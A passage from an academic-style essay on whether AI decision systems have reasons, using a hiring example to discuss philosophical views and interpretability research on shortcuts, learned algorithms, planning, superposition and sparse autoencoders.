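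The concession helps Graff, whose interpretative condition requires recognisable concerns. Zerilli could reply that the network aims at accurate predictions, and that from this perspective there is something to be said for any factor that predicts reoffending. That would answer one why-question, but a prisoner could still ask why accuracy should matter more than equal treatment, and a human official would owe him an answer.

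The intentional stance also drops the requirement that a reason explanation identify what produced the decision. Zerilli thinks it is often enough for an explanation to be brief, to have roughly the form of beliefs and desires, and to predict the system's behaviour well, even if it doesn't match what goes on inside. By that standard, the Scorer, the Network and the Rulebook all believe that applicants like April will leave soon, since attributing that belief to them predicts all three equally well. Absence is no longer an obstacle, but only because the requirement has been dropped. Herbert would get a correct description of a pattern in the Scorer's decisions, but he might mistake it for a step in the Scorer's reasoning.

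Zerilli also argues that explanations good enough for human deciders should normally be good enough for the machines that replace them. When a council bans tall buildings, nobody demands brain scans of the members who voted. People are satisfied with hearing the two or three considerations that weighed with most of them. Uwe Peters replies in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022) that people who give reasons often then regulate themselves so that those reasons are true of them. If Herbert tells a colleague that he rejected someone for lack of experience, he is under some pressure to treat the next inexperienced applicant the same way. An explanation tool that attributes this reason to a classifier puts no such pressure on the classifier. Peters's reply shows that a human's explanation can be a better guide to future decisions, but not that the classifier had no reason for the decision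 it has already made.

### Success and content

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the idea that people use AI systems because of how well they work. The 2022 article by Baum and colleagues suggests how working well might be connected to having reasons. A system that works well responds, in a wide range of situations, to facts that really count for or against a decision, so its good recommendations are not a matter of luck.

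Graff can accept all of this. A smoke detector responds reliably to smoke, and smoke is a good reason to leave a building, but the detector does not treat it as a reason for anything. In his thesis, Graff allows that systems could be "functionally moral", meaning that they respond to the morally important features of a situation without having moral reasons. He thinks this is feasible only in limited domains, because people have not reduced the skill of noticing such features to rules. A system's success shows which facts it tracks, but to show that it treats them as reasons, one would also need to establish something about its goals or internal states. In Schmidt and Steffen (2025), Schmidt holds that an autonomous system is trustworthy for a user only if the two have the same goal and the system is competent at pursuing it with the relevant information. A system that could literally share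 a goal would have at least one of the concerns that Graff finds missing.

The internal states would also need content, because April's likely departure can be a system's reason only if some state of the system is about her departure. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever stress in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that we have to know exactly what a system said before we can ask for its reason for saying it, and that the reason must have content as well. They offer a strategy for showing that AI systems can say things, even though these systems presumably have no mental states. It draws on externalism, the view that what a word or state is about depends partly on its history and its connections with the world.

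Even for the Network, it is unclear what the state represents. It is active for exactly those applicants who have April's three strengths and live outside the city. Researchers could label it "will probably leave soon" or "highly qualified and from out of town". No intervention on the state would favour one label over the other, because both predict the same outputs. An externalist could argue that the state is about leaving if it developed during training because such applicants had left. The choice of label matters to Herbert because he can see from the form that April is from out of town, but he might well dispute that she will leave.

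Cappelen and Dever also ask which kind of human reason explainable AI should be modeled on. They cite Maria Alvarez's distinction between motivating reasons and explanatory reasons. If John acts because Peter has betrayed him, his motivating reason is the betrayal. The fact that John knows about the betrayal also explains his action, but it is not what he acts on.

This distinction narrows the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose Herbert learns that the Network registered April as likely to leave and that this lowered her score. That is an explanatory reason, and Graff, who recommends causal explanations, need not object to it as long as the Network's states have content. Unlike a list of multiplications, this explanation shows Herbert what to check and lets him ask whether being likely to leave should count against April. It gives him most of what he wanted from a reason explanation,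 whether or not we call the Network's state a motivating reason.

### Language models

Graff's premises are most convincing for a classifier that turns a form into a score. A company could instead give the task to a language model that reads the CVs and the job description, plans how to compare the candidates and writes an argument for its choice.

Such a model can be far more flexible than the Network. If told that April will probably leave soon, it can count this against her for a permanent job and ignore it for a six-month one. It can suggest that Herbert ask about her plans, and drop the objection if he replies that she has just bought a house nearby. If its decisions change in these ways, and not just the arguments it writes, it is much harder to maintain that nothing in the model could ground an attitude of favouring.

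The interpretative condition is harder to meet. A language model can answer a series of why-questions, but the answers have to be accurate, and the concerns they mention have to belong to the model. The concerns a model mentions vary with its instructions. A model that argues from the company's interests in one conversation will argue from April's in the next if asked to represent her. Lawyers do this too, but they also have concerns of their own, such as their fees and reputations. Researchers could investigate whether a model has concerns of its own by assigning it many different roles and checking which considerations it gives weight to in every role.

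Graff's thesis contains a broader argument that would also apply to language models. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that AI systems have no moral reasons, now or in the foreseeable future, because they do not share our "form of life". According to Utrecht University's summary, *PhD defence Joris Graff*, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members teach one another and hold one another to account, and AI systems are not fully part of it. This is a serious argument about moral reasons, but it is less clear why a system would have to belong to a moral community to count an early departure against an applicant. "Not fully" also leaves room for degrees, since language models do learn from what people write and from their corrections, even if nobody holds a model responsible for a bad appointment.

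Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, is more favourable to AI systems and draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of reasons. For Brandom, giving a reason is a move in a social practice. People who assert something take on commitments, and they can lose their entitlement to the assertion if it conflicts with other things they have said. Marchettoni argues that an AI system can inhabit the space of reasons if it can play this game of giving and asking for reasons, and that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks does not prevent such a system from being a rational agent.

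Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies Brandom's standard to a short answer that the language model Claude Sonnet gave when asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The question is whether the model is giving reasons or only writing prose that looks like reasons. One answer is little evidence, because commitments show in later behavior. If a model tells Herbert that April's likely departure rules her out, it should also rule out a similar applicant an hour later, or withdraw or amend what it said. A language model can often do this within a conversation, but the commitment is lost if the next conversation starts without a record of the last. The self-regulation that Peters describes in people would also need such a record.

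Brandom's standard concerns what a system does in the practice, so it does not require structured reasoning. In principle, a system could keep all its commitments using an enormous table of past cases. It would then have reasons in Marchettoni's sense, although researchers would find no intermediate steps.

A system can also have reasons that are not the reasons for the decision at issue. Suppose Herbert's company connects a language model to the Scorer so that he can ask about its rankings. The language model tells him that the Scorer rejected April because she will probably leave soon, and it defends this well when he objects. It may play Brandom's game well enough to count as having reasons of its own. But the Scorer rejected April because her form was closer to those of the bad hires, and the language model had no part in that decision.

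## Whether trained models reason in steps

A person can be very good at something without being able to say how she does it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. One of his examples was cyclists, who keep their balance by steering along a series of slight curves. Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the curvature of the path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone ride. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a related distinction between knowing how and knowing that. He argued that people can act intelligently without first considering some truth about how to act. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly, so if intelligent action always required it, each act of considering would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever begin.

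Baum and colleagues use both ideas to explain how reasoning could be absent from a model. If people can have skill without reasoning, a model may too. The comparison is of limited help, because the cyclist's brain may well register her tilt and speed before it moves her arms. She would then have intermediate states that she cannot report, so they would be inaccessible rather than absent.

### A support vector machine worked by hand

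Support vector machines are the trained models least likely to reason in steps. Suppose a company describes each applicant by two numbers, and its trained model has two support vectors, (1, 1) labeled + and (3, 3) labeled −. Both weights are 1, the bias b is 0, and the kernel is K = exp(−squared distance / 2). A new applicant has the numbers (1.5, 1).

Squared distance to (1, 1): 0.5² + 0² = 0.25, so K = exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.88

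Squared distance to (3, 3): 1.5² + 2² = 6.25, so K = exp(−3.125) ≈ 0.04

Total: 0.88 − 0.04 = 0.84, so the output is +

With equal weights and no constant, the total is positive whenever the applicant is closer to (1, 1) than to (3, 3), which is exactly when her two numbers add up to less than 4. "Accept anyone whose numbers add up to less than 4" is therefore a short and correct description of everything this machine does. But the machine never adds the two numbers, so a researcher could not test the rule by changing their sum inside the machine.

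The calculation has intermediate values, 0.88 and 0.04, which each measure how closely the applicant resembles one earlier case. Whether the machine does any structured reasoning therefore depends on whether resemblance to a past case can be a reason. Judges in common-law countries treat it as one, and may follow an earlier decision even if they would have decided differently without it. The machine's labels have similar authority, since (1, 1) counts towards + only because somebody labelled it +.

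Lawyers, however, argue about which resemblances matter. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Precedent* (1987) that no two cases are alike in every respect, so a court needs some view of which likenesses are relevant. If an earlier case concerned a black car, it makes no difference that the new one concerns a blue car. A party who wants to avoid a precedent can point to a relevant difference. The support vector machine uses a fixed measure of likeness, in which equal differences in either number count equally. Its developers may have chosen this measure only because it is standard.

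If the people who set up a support vector machine had chosen and scaled the numbers carefully, and could defend their choices, "she closely resembles people who did badly here" would be a reason in much the way a precedent is. Otherwise it would be no more informative than the Scorer's comparison of April with past hires. So even for support vector machines, the absence of reasons depends partly on those choices.

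### Shortcuts and heuristics

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse who relied on questioners' facial expressions to answer questions he seemed to understand. He could not answer when he could not see a face. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that get good results from cues nobody meant them to use.

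*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a model among classifiers for a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The model used Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of a picture in one long list of statistics, and it recognised horses very accurately. So did a neural network that had learned from the same photographs. The researchers computed how much each pixel contributed to an answer. The important pixels lay on the horse and rider for the network, but mostly in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming the source of the picture.

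When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's support for "horse" dropped considerably, while the network's support barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse".

The classifier did have a reason for its answers, at least on the functional view, because the presence of the tag was information that pushed the output towards "horse". A reason explanation that mentioned the tag would have shown the developers exactly what was wrong. The case shows that developers cannot tell from a high test score how a model gets its answers, but it is not good evidence that the model lacked reasons.

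An automated analysis of the same classifier found that it recognised horses in four ways: by a horse and rider, by wooden hurdles, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide pictures. The neural network also relied on an irrelevant cue. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, because the padding continued a plain blue background.

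Arithmetic provides more direct evidence about steps, because people know several good procedures for it and can look for them in a model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on another problem and recorded which replacements changed the answer. In Llama3-8B, the components that mattered retained 96% of the model's performance when the researchers fixed the activity of everything else at its average. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5% of the layer) were enough in each of the 16 later layers.

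The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple numerical pattern, which they called a heuristic. One neuron was strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. Many small contributions like these make 158 the highest-scoring number for 226 − 68, although no single heuristic identifies it as the answer.

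To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the heuristic applied to, and by less on other problems. For individual problems, they also switched off neurons for several heuristics that applied to each. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other heuristics. In one model, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

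Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The models still have intermediate states that stand for something. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is one example, and the interventions show that such neurons affect the answers they should affect. But the models mostly lack a chain in which one result leads to the next, so an explanation of "158" would be a long list of weak considerations that happen to agree. The researchers also acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise, and that these models treat a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

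A later study found heuristics arranged in steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum as roughly 92. A parallel path works out the last digit from what amounts to a memorised table entry: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. (Asked how it did this, the model describes the method that children learn at school.)

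The same table entry is active when the model works out the year of a journal volume from the volume number and the year before the journal began. In one such text, the model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998, which ends in the last digit of 9 + 9.

Other models seem to lack this step. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a one-billion-parameter Llama model after extra training on arithmetic. A simple classifier could read the last digits of both numbers from the model's internal state, but the last digit of their sum was nearly absent. The model had learned no rule-like procedure for adding numbers beyond its training range.

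A failed search is not conclusive, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) says of its own failed attempts to explain how models carry digits. The Llama result is more persuasive because the model's behaviour also supports it. If the model had computed the last digit of the sum, it should have had less trouble with unfamiliar numbers.

### The argument from composable parts

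In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thoughts have parts, which people can recombine, and that thinking depends on how the parts fit together. This, they said, explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In the neural networks of the time, as they saw them, units only excited or inhibited one another, and a unit that stood for "John loves Mary" had no parts to recombine. They allowed that a network could implement a system of symbols, but thought that the symbols would then explain the thinking.

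A trained network that implemented a system of composable parts would be reasoning in steps. The argument is therefore evidence against reasoning in steps only if training does not produce such parts, and researchers can check that one network at a time.

### Addition on a circle

The most complete account of a learned procedure concerns modular addition, which is addition on a loop. On a clock, for example, five hours after ten is three. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a loop of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 − 113 = 13. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got almost all the others right.

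It does this by treating numbers as angles. If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, 55 is 55/113 of a full turn and 71 is 71/113. Turning by both amounts gives one full turn plus 13/113 of another, which ends at 13. The network also uses versions of the circle on which each number is k times as far round. The calculation has three steps, where w = 2πk/113.

1. The network converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).

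2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which it gets from the results of step 2:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 when c is the right answer. One value of k would be enough in theory, but some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 14, the right answer 13 scores 1 and the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. The network adds the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the wrong one only about 1.4.

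Nanda and colleagues found these cosines and sines in the network's weights and activity, and tested whether the network uses them. Removing the components for the five values of k from the output reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the other components slightly improved it. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. So the network has a state that stands for a + b, builds it from states that stand for a and b, and uses it to choose the answer. The parts are composable, since the network can combine pairs that were not in its training data.

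A network trained on one small task is very different from a hiring system, though. Even on this task, different networks can learn different procedures. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which some networks used a "Clock" procedure, which resembles how people read a clock, and others used a less familiar one called "Pizza".

### Looking ahead in games

Chess is a harder test, because a network could play well by recognising good-looking positions without considering what happens next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a separate program for searching possible continuations. They examined only the network, which proposes a move after processing the board once.

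In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should internally represent the rook's move before the knight has moved. Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could look for this representation on h4. In the computation for the original position, they replaced the numbers for h4 with those from a slightly altered position.

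Across the puzzles, doing this to the square of White's second move had a large effect. In one middle layer, the average reduction would lower a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, even the most sensitive other square had an average effect less than a third as large, measured in log odds.

Jenner and colleagues also tried a smaller intervention. They set to zero just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention entries, which control how much information passes from one square to another. In the example, this entry would carry information from h4 back to g6. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the change reduced a 50% probability of the right move to 18% or less. A simple classifier could also identify White's second move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy.

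From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers had selected about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play, but that this varies a lot with the position.

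A network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban provides evidence of longer plans. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without an explicit model of how the game works. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal state whether the player would later step onto a given square, and from which direction. They could also predict whether the player would push a box off that square, and in which direction. Classifiers given only the board did much worse.

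Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long route. They added the internal pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for a step in the right direction at the start of the long one. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% with random patterns. The equivalent change to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32%.

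These interventions are unusually convincing because they changed a whole sequence of moves as intended. The plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves before starting, as one would expect if the network was using the time to plan.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network and found a plan that predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the player sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how such a network plans. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps,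 so another path can take over.

### Recall and rhyme in language models

A language model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two ways. It can work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two often occur together. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does both at once. To test the two-step path, they suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for "capital" instead, the features for Texas remained active.

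The state and the request for its capital are separate parts, and the researchers could replace one while keeping the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked this structure. But Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they worked with a simplified copy of the model that they then checked against the original.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that two-step recall is often unreliable. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years. When a question named the person directly, every model answered correctly at least 99% of the time. When the models had to identify the person through someone else, without writing down the intermediate name, most did little better than guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion pieces of training text, reached about 50%, and most of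 their advantage disappeared when 500 pieces of unrelated text came before the question. Companies train their leading models on far more text, and larger models may do better, according to the study.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a failure that fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint more closely. Models can fail to combine two facts they have learned if the second fact did not appear as a second step in training. A system with fully composable parts should be able to combine any two facts it has learned. Shortcuts also inflate the apparent success rate. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), performance in one study fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed the questions that models could answer by direct association.

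The evidence on rhyme is similarly mixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active at the line break, before the second line begins. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time, and the model often rewrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. However, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

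*What's the plan?* (2026) defines planning as representing a goal in advance and choosing the words in between so that they lead to it. It reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more sceptical. In three model families, they could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced this state, the rhyme changed in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others went back to the rhyming word in the first line when producing the rhyme.

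A classifier that can read a rhyme from a model's internal state shows that the information is there, not that the model uses it, so researchers intervene on that state to test whether it does. Planning a rhyme requires both choosing the word in advance and writing the line to lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found evidence of only the first in the Qwen-3 models. In the larger ones, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final word. It also changed the words in between, but these did not lead up to the new rhyme any better. Given those words without the intervention, the models usually returned to the original rhyme.

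### Why one model can do both

Both a shortcut and a chain of steps can reduce a network's errors in training. In a typical language model, each layer adds its results to a running total, so both can contribute to the same answer. This is why the paths from Dallas to Austin can coexist. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) likewise notes that its evidence for heuristics does not rule out that the models also compute some comparisons exactly.

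The balance between memorised answers and a general procedure can change during training. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised its training examples. It then built the trigonometric procedure over about 8,000 passes through the data, while its results on new pairs remained poor. It had both for much of that time, and its performance suddenly improved only when the memorised answers faded. The researchers had penalised large weights, and the general procedure needs less total weight than many memorised answers. Without this penalty or something like it, the network did not make the switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a competition between two mechanisms. This account led to the correct prediction that networks could also switch back to memorising.

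Language models do not settle so clearly on one method, because their tasks differ so much. Memorising works well for common facts that few questions combine. Reasoning in steps is more useful when there are too many combinations to memorise, as in Sokoban, and when no cue gives away the answer. The birth-year and rhyme studies show that model size and training also matter. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that direct recall has more influence in weaker models and on harder questions, and that models do not always work out the steps in the order a person would.

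Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests that a large model may have a separate mechanism for flexible reasoning. It compares a small part of Claude's internal activity to the thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked this activity, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more demanding abilities. If this is right, a language model does much of its work without such reasoning but needs it for some of its most useful abilities.

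The steps do not always determine the output, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which Leela ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions. In 87% of them, the right move led to a sacrifice or similar loss of material, and the later layers increasingly favoured safer play. When the researchers counteracted this preference, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

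The same thing could happen to April. A hiring network might infer in steps that she would be an excellent manager, and its last layers might then lower her score because she did not resemble a typical safe choice. The network might reject the next applicant without any such steps, if it immediately classified him as similar to people it had rejected before.

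## Why a model's internal processes are hard to read

Herbert's company owns the Network and can print every weight in it and every activation, which is the number a unit produces while the Network processes April's form. In *Interpreting opacity*, Mcneill (2022) starts from the remark that we know everything that goes on inside artificial neural networks, and then asks about the gaps in our explanations of them. If people can look up every number, it is unclear what could be inaccessible.

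People who inspect a model's internal numbers can't see what those numbers stand for. Suppose unit 2,317 has an activation of 0.84 when the model processes April's form. The inputs have meanings because somebody designed the form, and the output has one because the company acts on it, but nobody gave unit 2,317 a meaning. Training only adjusted its weights to reduce errors. According to Søgaard, neural networks typically have parameters with no defined meaning. A unit's place in its layer is also arbitrary. If engineers swap two units together with all their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before, so a layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements.

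Researchers can try to interpret a unit by looking at which inputs activate it. This works for some units, but *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) explains that studying single units is often unhelpful, because each one does simple arithmetic that, in isolation, does not show what the unit contributes to the network's behaviour. Rabiza recommends two strategies that biologists use to study organisms. Decomposition breaks a system's behaviour down into simpler functions, and localisation finds the parts that perform them. Localisation is difficult in neural networks because the parts have no visible boundaries.

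### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "has founded a company". In a distributed representation, each feature corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Suppose a layer with two units represents one feature as (0.8, 0.6) and another as (−0.6, 0.8). Both units respond to both features, but anyone who knows the patterns can read the features separately. To read the first, they multiply the two activations by 0.8 and 0.6 respectively and add the results. The sum is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 when only the first feature is present, and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 when only the second is.

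A layer with two units can represent only two features without interference between them. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, and the features interfere with each other to some extent. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a layer with n dimensions may represent many more than n features.

Suppose a hiring network stores three features as patterns across two units: "has founded a company" as (1, 0), "has worked for a competitor" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "is returning from a career break" as (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, the patterns point to the corners of a triangle. When an applicant has more than one feature, the network adds the corresponding patterns.

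| Applicant | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Founder | 1 | 0 |
| Competitor | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Career break | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Competitor and career break | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The first unit is −0.5 both for an applicant from a competitor and for one returning from a career break, so a researcher who looks only at that unit cannot tell which feature the applicant has. The second unit is 0 both for a founder and for someone with none of the three features.

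The network's next layer can tell the features apart because it can use both units. To detect the competitor feature, it multiplies the activations by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. An applicant from a competitor gets 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. A founder and someone returning from a career break each get −0.5, which the function g turns into 0. This method fails only when features occur together. An applicant who comes from a competitor and is also returning from a career break gets 0.5 for each feature instead of 1, and someone with all three features looks the same as someone with none. If such combinations are rare, the network can represent a third feature with only occasional mistakes.

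*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks store features in superposition. The networks arranged features in pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, and the switch between using superposition and not using it was abrupt. The paper cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks.

A researcher studying a real network has the activations but no list of patterns. If she sees (−1, 0), she might think it means the applicant has the second and third features, represents the opposite of being a founder, or is the pattern for a fourth feature. She could plot a few thousand applicants and see three arms if there were only two units, but with 4,000 units and an unknown number of features, she needs a program to find the patterns.

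### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used method of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early paper that applied the method to language models.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer, a list h, for each piece of text.

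2. They train the autoencoder to turn each list into a much longer one, f, and then to rebuild the original from it:

   f = g(Ah + p)

   ĥ = Bf + q

A and B are tables of weights, and p and q are lists of constants. Each column of B is a candidate pattern, and each number in f is the strength of the corresponding pattern in h.

3. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first part is the error in rebuilding h. The second is a penalty for using many patterns at once, and λ sets its size. (Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries in f and set the rest to zero.)

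4. Researchers, or more often a language model, look at the texts in which an entry of f is largest and write a label for it, such as "mentions a competitor".

Researchers call the entries of f features too, although it is an open question whether each one matches something the model uses.

The penalty lets the autoencoder find the triangle. An applicant from a competitor produces (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with a pattern pointing in that direction can rebuild this with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 1λ. One with patterns pointing left, (−1, 0), and up, (0, 1), can rebuild it just as well, but it needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the pattern that the network uses.

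The penalty can also make the autoencoder learn misleading features. Suppose many applicants from competitors are also returning from a career break. Each of them produces (−1, 0). Rebuilding that from the two true patterns incurs a penalty of 2λ, whereas using a single pattern pointing left incurs only λ. An autoencoder with a spare entry would learn a feature for the combination, even if the network's later layers always treat the two facts separately. If Herbert then heard that an applicant's rejection was due to "left a competitor and took a break", he could not tell whether the network or the autoencoder had combined the two facts.

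Real features show similar distortions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a specific feature can take over some of the cases a general feature would cover, so that the general one comes to represent something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The researchers also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as they added more of them to their program. A bigger program captures more of the model's activity but breaks it into smaller pieces, so size alone will not produce features at the level of detail a person wants.

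A label that fits a feature well is weaker evidence of what a model has learned than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a label and then used it to judge whether marked words were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the labels for the random copies did about as well as those for the trained models. As a control, the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, and the labels then did little better than guessing.

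Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Language is sparse, in that any given word or topic is absent from most texts, and a random network may largely preserve that sparsity. If "Yale" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, it will still produce a recognisable pattern after several rounds of random multiplication. An autoencoder can find that pattern and a language model can label it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about Yale.

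In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract, while the features of the random copies stayed tied to one word or a few. Autoencoders may therefore be finding something real in trained models, but the result shows that the usual scores cannot tell a learned feature from one that comes from the text. Heap and colleagues recommend comparison with random networks as a routine check.

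Two autoencoders trained on the same model and the same text can also learn different features, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared runs that differed only in these starting weights. With 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with a penalty like the one above were more consistent across runs than those that keep a fixed number of entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity but should not be taken for a complete list of what it uses.

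*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this disagreement look less serious. The paper estimated for each feature how likely a similar one was to reappear in another run. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of wording.

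The unstable features were not just noise either. A group of related features might occupy a flat plane within the layer's 4,000 dimensions. Two directions are enough to describe every point on the plane, and many pairs would work, so one run might settle on north and east, and another on north-east and north-west. The two runs would share no features but would have found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial model with known features in which this happened.

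If the fact that counted against April corresponds to a stable feature, researchers should be able to give Herbert the same reason from separate runs. If the feature is unstable, they might be able to tell him only which region of the network's activity was involved. A feature with a small average effect can also decide an unusual applicant's case, because a feature that applies to one applicant in 10,000 hardly changes the model's overall performance.

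### Attribution graphs

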